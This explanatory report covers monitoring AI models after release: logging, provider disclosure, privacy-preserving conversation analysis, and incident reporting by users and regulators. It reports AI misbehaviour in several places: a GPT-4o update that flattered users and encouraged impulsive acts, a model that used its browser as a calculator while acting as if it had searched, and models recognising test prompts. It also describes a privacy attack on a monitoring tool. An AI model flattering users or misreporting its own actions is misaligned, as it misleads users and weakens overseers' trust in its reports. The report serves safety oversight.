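# Monitoring AI models after release through user reports, regulator inspections and vetted researcher access

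## What monitoring after release is for, and who sees what

Post-market monitoring of AI is the systematic gathering and analysis of information about an AI model or product after its release. AI companies, regulators and outside researchers all do it, drawing on what companies publish, reports from users and other people the technology affects, inspections by public authorities, and the work of researchers and outside testers who get access to data or a model. "Post-market" is a term from product-safety law, while technical writers mostly say "post-deployment". *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, defines post-deployment monitoring broadly as any type of measurement of a system once it is at least partly in working use. After workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten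 federal agencies, Rao, Keller and colleagues found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary but few settled methods for doing it.

### What tests before release miss

Every test before release rests on assumptions about how people will use a model, as *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out. Those assumptions are easy to make for a spam filter but much harder for a general-purpose AI model, the EU AI Act's term for the class that includes large language models. According to the law firm Matheson (2026), the Act defines such a model as one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. What it can do depends on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the product around it. This is partly why methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and most organisations do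 not systematically list the misuses they can foresee, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

Ordinary use also changes. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people were bringing deeply personal problems to its chatbot ChatGPT far more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

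Scale is a separate problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, a figure that Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics attributes to OpenAI's chief executive. The percentages come to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. ChatGPT may have answered most of them well, but a fault in even a small share of these conversations would affect thousands of people.

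Rarer faults are even harder to find in testing. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of one million conversations has less than a one-in-ten chance of containing it. If 800 million users each held one conversation a week, the same failure would happen about 80 times a week.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by OpenAI researchers to close the gap with better tests. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off at a user's message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and an automated grader counted how often it misbehaved. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the rates. The simulation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less frequent 92%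 of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. These figures cover only misbehaviours whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold and for which both methods gave a forecast.

The simulation also avoids the problem that models can often recognise conventional tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each conventional test as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

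Still, the forecast for one fault, "calculator hacking", was 21 times too low. In this fault, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and measured 35.2. They blame differences between the simulated and the real environment, which engineers may be able to fix. Even with that fix, the method would probably miss the one-in-10-million failure, an example Williams and colleagues give themselves. The method also runs on logs from earlier releases, so it depends on monitoring and cannot replace it.

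Providers also keep changing models that are already in use. In late April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had done well in standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the rollout on a Friday and began a full rollback the following Monday, a quick response, though to a fault that many users could notice for themselves.

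A company that builds a product on someone else's model can change the model's behaviour too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further) to sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A firm that wanted only a friendlier tone could accidentally make its product less reliable and would not see the problem in the usual benchmark scores.

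Tests before release are still necessary, because monitoring mostly finds a harm after someone has suffered it, and a fix at that stage disrupts everyone who has come to rely on the product. Monitoring supplements those tests because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) states, even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm.

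### The model, the system and the people around them

A model is the trained network. An AI system is a product that combines one or more models with instructions, filters, a user interface and perhaps a search tool or a database. Much confusion about who should monitor what comes from treating the two as the same thing.

Suppose a large AI laboratory develops a language model. A small software firm builds a chatbot on it for public offices, and a city housing office buys the chatbot. Caseworkers use it to summarise applications for social housing and to draft replies.

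Under the AI Act, a *provider* is whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The laboratory is therefore the provider of the model, and the software firm is the provider of the chatbot. The firm is also a *downstream provider* because it builds on the laboratory's model. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's glossary, the Act also uses this term for a company that builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but the hard cases usually involve two companies.

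The housing office is the *deployer* because it uses the system under its own authority. The caseworker who types into the chatbot is the *user*. The applicant is an *affected person*. If the chatbot leaves her disability out of its summary, she may lose her place in the queue without ever knowing that the office uses a chatbot.

The difference between model and system affects what monitoring can find. In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to three changes in the product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. A new instruction to keep answers short, combined with other prompt changes, had hurt the quality of the code. The interface other companies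 use to send requests to the model was unaffected. Someone who monitored only the model would have found nothing wrong, and a downstream provider with its own product on the same model would have had no reason to complain.

Faults can also start in the laboratory's model. If that model handles some kinds of disability evidence badly, every product built on it may do the same, and each downstream provider will see only its own share of the cases.

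### Who holds which information

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the relevant information into three kinds. Different parties hold different kinds, which explains much of why monitoring is difficult.

*Model integration and usage information* covers which products contain a model, which industries and regions use them, and how heavily. The model's host usually has this information. A host is the company that runs the model on its servers and sells access to it. It can be the developer itself or a cloud company, as when Microsoft hosts models from the French developer Mistral. In the housing example, the host knows how many requests the software firm sends each month. The text of those requests also passes through its servers, but customers expect confidentiality, so the host may do no more than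 scan it automatically for misuse. A regulator could use hosts' usage figures to find out, for example, that half the housing offices in a country depend on one model. Hosts are reluctant to share these figures. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, attribute this to competition and privacy, and note that outsiders have had to rely on surveys and estimates of web traffic instead.

*Application usage information* covers what people do with a product, including chat logs, feedback, the tools the system calls and the purpose of a request. The application's provider, here the software firm, holds most of it. The laboratory will not learn that its model is summarising housing files unless someone downstream records this and reports it. Deployers also miss some usage. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that employees use AI services through personal accounts and devices, which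 leaves the employer with no record.

*Impact and incident information* concerns harms, near misses and slower effects on society, such as changes in employment. No company in the chain routinely collects it. The applicant knows she lost her place but not why. The housing office may have her complaint on file without connecting it to the chatbot. Stein and colleagues therefore suggest that observation works better here than requests to companies, and the methods they list include incident reports and surveys of affected groups.

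To show that the chatbot harmed her, an investigator would have to combine three records: the complaint, which establishes the harm; the software firm's log, which shows which summary the caseworker read; and the host's records, which show which version of the model produced it and which other products were using that version at the time. If any of these is missing, the most anyone can say is that something went wrong in an office that used AI. Stein and colleagues call combining such records "interconnected" monitoring and argue that governments have to bring it about, since companies have little incentive to share information. Monitoring is similarly divided in hospitals. According to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), developers of health AI track drift and stability while the organisations that adopt it monitor safety in clinical work, and data silos may keep the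 two kinds of monitoring separate.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. If the software firm ran such a model on its own machines, the laboratory would receive no usage data, and nobody could collect it at scale from thousands of such small hosts. A provider that must publish how much misuse it detects also has a reason to detect less, a drawback that Stein and colleagues note in their own list of data worth requesting.

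### Waiting for reports and going looking

Monitoring can be passive or active, and drug regulators use both. Passive monitoring relies on people to report problems, while active monitoring involves looking for them, for instance by searching a sample of conversations, surveying affected people or testing the live product at intervals.

The Claude Code episode shows that passive monitoring can catch faults a company's own checks miss. Anthropic's tests and its staff's daily use did not reproduce the problems at first, and the company credits users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples online with making the fixes possible. But Anthropic began looking into reports in early March and resolved the last of the three faults only on 20 April, in part because the early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones. Some customers felt dismissed in the meantime; Fortune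 (2026) quotes complaints that the company had "gaslit" them.

Those were expert users with a strong interest in the quality of the output. Passive monitoring works less well where people do not mind the fault or do not know about it. The users in OpenAI's small trial liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and the company believes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had added as a training signal, helped cause the problem. The housing applicant cannot report a chatbot she has never heard of. Reports also do not show how many bad conversations went unreported, so a hundred complaints might reflect a hundred bad conversations or a hundred thousand.

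Active monitoring can supply that denominator. OpenAI used it to estimate how many users show signs of crisis. The company defined the signs in detail, had clinicians review the definitions, and then measured how often the signs appeared in real traffic. Rare events are hard to measure accurately this way. By OpenAI's estimate, 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 500 in a million. A detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages would flag about 450 real cases and almost 10,000 false ones per million messages. Small changes to the detector can therefore change the published figure substantially, as the company acknowledges.

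This kind of search also finds only what someone has defined beforehand, and it means that software, and sometimes people, read private conversations. Stein and Dunlop warn that political freedom would suffer if governments did the scanning.

### Four channels and the laws behind them

People outside a company have four main ways to learn how its AI behaves after release.

| Channel | What it can show | What it leaves out | Whose cooperation it needs |
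|---|---|---|---|
| Publication by providers | Test results, known limitations, totals for use and misuse | Whatever the provider did not measure or chose to keep private | The provider's |
| Reports from users and affected people | Particular failures in real use, including ones nobody tested for | How common a failure is; harms that people enjoy, overlook or cannot trace to AI | People willing to report, and someone who reads the reports |
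| Inspection by regulators | Internal documents, logs, answers to formal questions | Events that no company recorded; matters the regulator does not know to ask about | The provider's, under legal compulsion |
| Access for researchers and outside evaluators | Patterns across many users of a service; a model's behaviour under independent tests | Anything beyond the data or access granted | The provider's, and for some data a regulator's approval |

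Publication, inspection and much research rely on records that a company chose or was required to keep. If the software firm in the housing example stores no logs, there are none for a regulator to demand or a researcher to study. Reports from users and affected people don't depend on the company's records, which makes them valuable even though they make poor statistics.

A handful of laws decide how far each channel is open:

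- The **AI Act**, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for providers and deployers of AI systems and for providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable models, those with "systemic risk".
- The **Code of Practice** is a voluntary EU document from 2025 that model providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act.
- The **Digital Services Act (DSA)**, the EU's 2022 law on online services, puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, and gives approved researchers a route to their data.
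- California's **SB 53** requires developers of the most advanced models to be open about their safety frameworks and to report certain incidents.
- New York's **RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It creates a state office that must let both developers and members of the public report critical safety incidents, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

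## What providers record and what they publish

An investigator looking into the housing applicant's case would need the software firm's log from one afternoon, which the firm may already have deleted. Whether such a case can be investigated depends largely on what providers record and how long they keep it.

### What belongs in the record

Providers need to start keeping records before an incident happens. By the time a provider learns of one, the relevant information is often scattered or overwritten, according to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice for models with systemic risk. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) set out what a provider should log from the start. The core of the log is the user's input, the model's output, and the model version and settings that produced it. The version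 matters because providers often change their products. In the Claude Code episode, a complaint without a date or version could have concerned any of three faults, or none.

Logs for agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a file store) need to be fuller, with every action the agent took and every change to its task or permissions. This is because if an agent deletes the wrong folder, the user's request and the agent's final message may both look harmless.

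The provider should also keep a dated list of its own changes, including model updates, further training, new tools and adjustments to safety filters. The record also includes alerts from those filters, which providers run in layers, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Fast filters screen messages as they pass, slower ones recheck whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of pooled logs can find failures that the fast filters miss. These checks can produce more alerts than staff can comfortably review, so a provider may merge or suppress some. Sidhu and colleagues want the suppression rules to be open to audit. Otherwise, a month with few alerts could mean either that little went wrong or that someone raised the alert threshold.

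Signatories of the Code promise to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years and technical documentation of a model for at least ten years after its release. Neither promise covers ordinary conversations, whose retention depends on company policy, contracts and privacy law. *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (Field) reported that Anthropic would keep consumers' chats for five years unless they opted out of their use in training. The change did not apply to business products or the API that other companies build on, according to Plushcap (2025), a site that summarises company blogs. The longest record therefore comes from consumers who allow training, and those who opt out may well include many of the people with the most sensitive conversations.

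### Eleven ways to watch a model

Signatories also promise to monitor a model for as long as it is on the market. The monitoring should show whether the model's systemic risks are still acceptable and whether signatories need to update the report they gave the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for such models. Measure 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter lists eleven example methods. Signatories must take the list into account but need not use every method.

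| Method | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from users | Faults that people notice and dislike, such as a drop in quality | Misses faults that people enjoy, such as flattery |
| Anonymous reporting channels | Problems that staff or customers fear to raise under their own names | Hard to follow up |
| Forms for serious incidents | Grave harms, with dates and details | Someone must first connect the harm to the model |
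| Bug bounties (payments for reported flaws) | Security holes and ways round safeguards | Shows what can go wrong but not how often it does |
| Community tests and public leaderboards | Changes in ability; differences between models | Providers can tune a model to the test |
| Regular talks with affected groups | Harms to people who never use the product | Depends on who gets invited |
| Watching code repositories, malware, forums and social media | Misuse in the open, including of models on other people's machines | Misses private use |
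| Support for outside scientific studies | Slow or subtle effects that need a careful design | Slow |
| Privacy-preserving logging, metadata and watermarks | How common a use or behaviour is; where an output came from | Logs cover only traffic the provider handles |
| Records of broken usage rules and what followed | Repeat offenders; whether a ban or filter worked | Misses misuse that nobody caught |
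| Watching what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning | Unsafe reasoning behind an ordinary-looking answer | The written reasoning may not match what drove the answer |

The last three methods draw mainly on the provider's private records, while the others depend on people outside the company, who have to come forward or be found. Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give independent evaluators access to the model.

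The list has a narrow purpose. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but only where these stem from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A chatbot that handles disability evidence badly would probably not be covered, even if many housing offices used it.

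### What companies say they do

Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of eleven developers, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Eight clearly describe a bug bounty, seven describe some monitoring of users, and six describe a channel for reports. Six describe monitoring the model's outputs, while the other five are vague about it. About half have a dedicated process for investigating incidents.

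Only two developers describe a way to track their models in other people's products. NVIDIA puts watermarks in its models' output, and Microsoft offers customers a tool for monitoring their own applications. None of the survey's company summaries mention regular talks with affected groups, the method most likely to reach the housing applicant. Judging by what they publish, developers have first adopted the methods closest to ordinary computer security.

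A survey of documents can make a company's monitoring look weaker or stronger than it is. Sidhu and colleagues found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's framework, yet Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company analyses samples of its users' conversations and passes aggregate data on rule-breaking to its safeguards team. A company can also promise monitoring in its framework and carry it out badly, and readers could not tell this from the framework alone.

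Even good automated monitoring misses some problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Those incidents were service failures, which engineers are used to measuring. Automated monitors are likely to be worse at detecting harm that is spread thinly over many people.

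### Studying conversations that nobody reads

Providers hold far more conversations than staff could read, and most users would not want them to try. Several companies therefore let a language model do the reading and show analysts only totals. The best-documented tool is Anthropic's, first called Clio and now Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how it works:

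1. The tool draws a sample of conversations. For each of three outside studies in 2026, the sample held about 250,000.
2. Claude, Anthropic's model, reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user is working on. Its instructions tell it to leave out identifying details.
3. A program groups similar answers into clusters.
4. The program drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
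5. Claude writes a short description of each remaining cluster, and a model checks the description for leaked personal details.
6. Analysts receive the descriptions and the number of conversations behind each.

*Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, attributes its privacy protection to the combination of these layers. Anthropic employees get no access to raw conversations through it, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*

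A Stanford lab found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. This finding would be useful to a provider that tested its model mainly on trivial tasks.

The tool may still expose private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of the tool, running it on invented medical chats mixed with real conversations from a public dataset. Their attacker could plant conversations in the data and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attack recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, with almost no wrong answers. The automated privacy check missed major leaks. Fewer chats were vulnerable when the dataset was larger.

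Anthropic later commissioned privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the clusters of the three studies. They spent two weeks on it and identified nobody. But they worked from finished output, whereas Annamalai and colleagues began by planting chats. Anthropic considers planting possible but impractical, because it reveals the sampling dates only after a study, and planted chats would have to be randomly selected from an enormous volume of traffic and then pass a human review. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that more such people will be involved as the programme grows. They want formal guarantees, which put a mathematical limit on what the output can reveal about any one person. For now, a stranger who reads the published clusters seems to pose little danger, but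 the Imperial test does not show how much danger an attacker with inside knowledge would pose.

The minimum cluster size that protects privacy also hides rare harms. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 such conversations. With a minimum of 50, a figure that Annamalai and colleagues give as an example, those 25 would disappear or merge into a broader cluster. On a service with 800 million conversations a week, the same fault would occur 80,000 times a week. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which will improve privacy but hide more of these harms.

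Errors are also hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic threw out the answers to one question in a study by an Oxford lab because it suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading clusters. Questions about harm are especially prone to error because if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will do so even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic's check of the tool found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster, but the check covered only conversation topics, not judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's mood. The company therefore warns against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends counting with fixed categories instead.

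The tool also cannot track users over time, because each study draws a new sample. If a user's delusions deepened over two months of daily chats, the tool would at best pick up a few of those chats, without linking them.

### A figure only OpenAI could publish

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, show signs of suicidal planning. It used fixed categories for the count. Only OpenAI had the conversations needed to make this estimate.

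The figure covers one week, and weekly figures can't simply be added together because the same person may be counted in more than one week. The total for a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the same people showed these signs every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each time. Only OpenAI could narrow this range, by following accounts from week to week.

The figure also counts people in apparent distress and does not measure how well ChatGPT responded to them. For judging the product, the share of these people who received bad answers matters more than the share of users in distress. If ChatGPT answered 1% of these people badly, 12,000 people a week would have received a bad answer. At 10%, the number would be 120,000.

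Outsiders could not check either number used to calculate the 1.2 million. The number of users was a round figure from the chief executive, and accounts are not quite the same as people. The share depended on a detector that OpenAI ran on conversations it could not hand over. Clinicians had reviewed the definitions, but outsiders could not sample flagged conversations to see how many came from people such as novelists or worried parents, or sample unflagged ones to see what the detector had missed.

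An independent team of clinicians could do that check under a duty of confidentiality, though strangers would then read some of the most private messages people write. Measuring a trend would be easier than that check. A single estimate cannot show whether a later model or safeguard made anything better, but OpenAI could repeat the count at fixed intervals with the same definitions and publish any change to the detector along with the result.

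### How much providers disclose

Figures of this kind are scarce. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they make public about their main model. ("Foundation model" is a common name for what the AI Act calls a general-purpose AI model.) The average score was about 41 out of 100. Developers earned 43% of the points on post-deployment monitoring, which includes bug bounties, protection for outside testers and procedures for reporting incidents. They earned 29% on impact, which includes the main products built on a model and the largest government contracts for it. They earned 25% on usage data, which covers how much people use the model, for what and where.

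The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter, and only seven companies prepared their own reports, down from 14. Still, some of the decline is real. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, for instance, had published its energy use in 2024 but no longer did. The scores describe models that were current in May 2025, all of which have long since been superseded.

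Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, published a newer assessment, the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed over 150 documents to write it, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They assessed, among other things, how far 13 providers had improved at sharing usage information and reporting incidents. They found uneven progress, and a shift towards non-public disclosure in both voluntary commitments and recent laws.

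### What providers cannot see

Developers may not publish some usage data because they don't have it, since they receive no logs when other people run their published weights. Wan and colleagues gave no points for usage data to Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which had all released the weights of the models being scored.

But developers' lack of information about their users explains at most part of the zero scores. Google, Mistral and xAI also earned nothing, although they offered their models through their own interfaces. IBM published its model's weights and still earned 80%. Wan and colleagues also generally give credit to a company that admits it lacks a piece of information and names whoever holds it, so even a developer with no view of its users could earn points. Meta and DeepSeek also run their own chatbots and could publish figures for those.

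Contracts can also limit what providers record, because some business customers buy access on the condition that the provider keeps no prompts or answers. A filter can still scan the text as it passes, but afterwards only a count of alerts may remain. Anthropic left all business and API customers (those who connect their own software to the model) out of the three outside studies, so if the housing office's chatbot ran on Claude, its caseworkers' requests would have been missing from every published cluster. The Code allows for such gaps, since signatories must document how their model fits into other products only as far as they are aware of it.

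Other harms happen offline, where the provider's logs don't record them. The provider may have a complete record of the summary that left out the applicant's disability, but it would look like any other completed task and wouldn't show that she lost her place in the queue days later. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that some harms, especially diffuse ones, can be detected only through reports from the people affected.

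### What publication costs

Privacy is one of several reasons providers give for publishing little. It is a strong reason to withhold conversations but a weak one to withhold totals, because nobody can identify a particular person from the statement that 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning. Totals become a privacy risk when they describe small groups, such as the users in one town who asked about one illness.

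Trade secrets are harder to judge from outside. Competitors can learn from usage figures which markets are growing and which customers matter. Yet Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, earned every point for usage data. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers, although one company that declined to take part in the index argued that this sort of transparency does not suit such firms. Wan and colleagues infer that disclosure depends mostly on a company's own choices. Still, none of the three runs a mass-market chatbot, so they risk less public embarrassment from openness than OpenAI or Google might.

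Security justifies some gaps in what providers publish, because a detailed account of how users got round a safeguard would help others do the same. In the three outside studies, Anthropic altered or removed clusters mainly for that reason, and told the researchers each time. The changes affected less than 5% of the clusters and less than 5% of the conversations in each study. If that is typical, providers can address security concerns by editing a usage report and seldom need to withhold it.

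Selective disclosure is the hardest problem to fix, because each published figure may be accurate while the choice of figures misleads. Anthropic concedes that the analyses AI companies publish often answer questions the companies chose themselves. *Who Evaluates AI’s Social Impacts?* (2025) similarly found in interviews that developers tended to put off disclosing facts only they can report, such as the origin of training data and the working conditions of content moderators, unless disclosure helped to sell the product or satisfied a regulator. If providers had to publish a fixed list of figures, with definitions, on fixed dates, they would have less room to choose, although they could still look less hard for whatever they had to report.

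Under the Code, the AI Office receives each signatory's full report on a model, and normally gets an update at least every six months for the most capable models. Signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, so outside readers cannot easily tell whether an omission is justified.

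## Taking reports from users and affected people

When a harm happens offline, as the housing applicant's did, the provider will probably never learn of it unless someone reports it.

### How much people catch

Sidhu and colleagues cite a finding that people reported 38.3% of AI cloud incidents. The figure comes from Microsoft's records of incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI, which sells access to OpenAI's models. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of these incidents, all closed cases from June 2020 to February 2024, with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. People had reported only 13.7% of the incidents in those other services.

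"People" includes Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, so the figure does not show how much ordinary users contributed. It also gives little information about harm. Among the severe AI cases that Chen and colleagues examined closely, about half involved slow or failing service and over a third involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, such as poor answers or a broken content filter, though users often reported those cases.

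The gap between AI and other services may have narrowed since, because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of software. The records also leave out any fault that neither a person nor a monitor noticed, so 38.3% is not the share of all faults that monitors miss.

False alarms made up 6.6% of people's reports, compared with 11.0% of monitor alerts. But people's reports were harder to act on. Staff had to pass 14.3% of them on to another team, compared with 9.3% of monitor alerts, and the problems they described took longer to fix. One reason is that a monitor alert often identifies the failing service and links to repair instructions. A good report form can capture some of this detail.

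### When ratings and complaints disagree

User feedback can also mislead a provider, as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by rewarding replies that score well on several measures, and the update added these ratings as a new measure. OpenAI believes that the ratings and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main measure that had limited flattery.

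A rating records someone's reaction to a single reply, and flattery is pleasant to receive. But *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users complained after the release that the model had become obsequious. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. That night, before the full rollback began, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

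OpenAI also drew on internal signals, so the complaints may not have been decisive. A user whose delusions the model was encouraging might have rated it highly. Providers should therefore not treat ratings as a measure of safety, and it makes sense to give users a separate button that sends reports of harm to safety staff.

Users also had to work out that the model had changed, because OpenAI had not announced the update in advance and its release notes gave little detail. The company has since promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations. That should make complaints more precise, since users will know what changed and when.

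### Who may report, and to whom

Anyone setting up a reporting channel must first decide who may use it. A channel limited to experts gets fewer, better-documented reports. But Wei and Heim (2026) argue in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* for wide coverage where knowledge of harm is scattered. They point to pesticides in the United States, where farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories all contribute reports. For AI, similar reports could come from relatives, teachers, doctors and advice centres. For example, a tenants' adviser who sees ten rejected applicants may notice a pattern that no single applicant could see.

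The provider is often the best place to report an urgent fault, because it can find the conversation in its logs and change the product. A report button in the product can automatically attach the conversation, the time and the model version. But someone who never uses the product will not see the button. The provider also decides what happens to complaints against itself. Wei and Heim write that some model developers have no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms do not always record what the harm was.

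A regulator that receives reports can compel a company to act. Letting the public report to regulators has improved product safety in other industries, according to Wei and Heim. But people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to a body that can punish them, and a regulator may not want to invite reports that make it look ineffective. American aviation addresses this by having NASA run its voluntary reporting system, since NASA does not regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity. Wei and Heim conclude that learning from mistakes and punishing them usually require separate systems, because each needs a different design.

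In the United States, consumers can complain about an AI product to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC does not resolve individual cases, but it adds complaints to a database that other law-enforcement agencies can search, so a complaint can contribute to a later investigation. California's SB 53 creates a public hotline for reporting "critical safety incidents", such as injury or death caused by loss of control of an advanced model. Few members of the public will ever witness one, and the housing applicant's case would not qualify.

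Independent databases also take reports, though mostly about cases already public. The AI Incident Database records "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm" (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). Anyone can submit a case, but the form has a field for the web address of a source document. Editors then check whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, but they don't rule on whether every claim is true.

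The database also accepts near misses if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a scammer clones a relative's voice and a bank employee stops the transfer, the case counts. A wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't count.

A similar repository takes reports through the form *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, which also asks for links to trusted coverage. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, draws its cases from news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor's data supplier processes over 150,000 articles a day.

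These databases are useful to a journalist or researcher who wants to preserve a known case or find similar ones. They are a poor place for a first report, because the person reporting has no article to link to. They also reflect what editors choose to cover, so a harm can fade from the data while it continues. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* describes how coverage moves between themes, with some losing attention over time.

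No single recipient suits every report. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. With several recipients, people may not know where to report, so each recipient needs a way to forward reports meant for another.

### From the form to the reply

An affected person can usually say what happened and when, but not which model was involved or why it failed. A form for the public should therefore require only what happened, roughly when, which organisation or product was involved, what harm followed, and whether anyone is still in danger. Screenshots, a link to the conversation and the model's name can be optional. It also helps to let people mark a date as known, estimated or unknown, as Sidhu and colleagues mention.

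Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance, as on a short form, may produce vague answers unless someone investigates afterwards. They also found little work on how to help people with limited technical knowledge to report. Until there is more such work, it seems safer to keep the form simple and put the effort into follow-up questions.

The form's designer must also decide whether to require a name. Named reports are easier to follow up, and requiring names discourages made-up reports. But some people will stay silent if they must identify themselves. A reasonable default for the public is a confidential channel, in which the recipient knows the reporter's name but withholds it from others. Insiders need the option of full anonymity. Staff can now question anonymous reporters through a secure inbox, so the need for follow-up is a weaker reason to require names than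 it used to be.

Staff then sort reports by urgency. Continuing danger to someone's life should come first, followed by grave harm that has already happened and faults that may be affecting many people at once. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no standard system for this. Software security offers one model. The maintainers of curl, a free program for moving data across the internet, use four levels of severity. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimates in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that they could quickly place over 90% of recent submissions below the top two levels.

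The recipient of a report should rate the severity of the problem itself. Stenberg says security researchers almost never understate a problem, but affected people may well do so. An applicant might report losing a place in a queue without suspecting that the same fault had made hundreds of others lose theirs.

Sorting reports by severity can also lead to some being neglected. At Microsoft, low-severity AI incidents took the longest to resolve because staff often left them open. Small harms spread over many people will tend to be rated low-severity, so someone needs to review the low-severity reports together at regular intervals, using statistical tests to separate patterns from noise.

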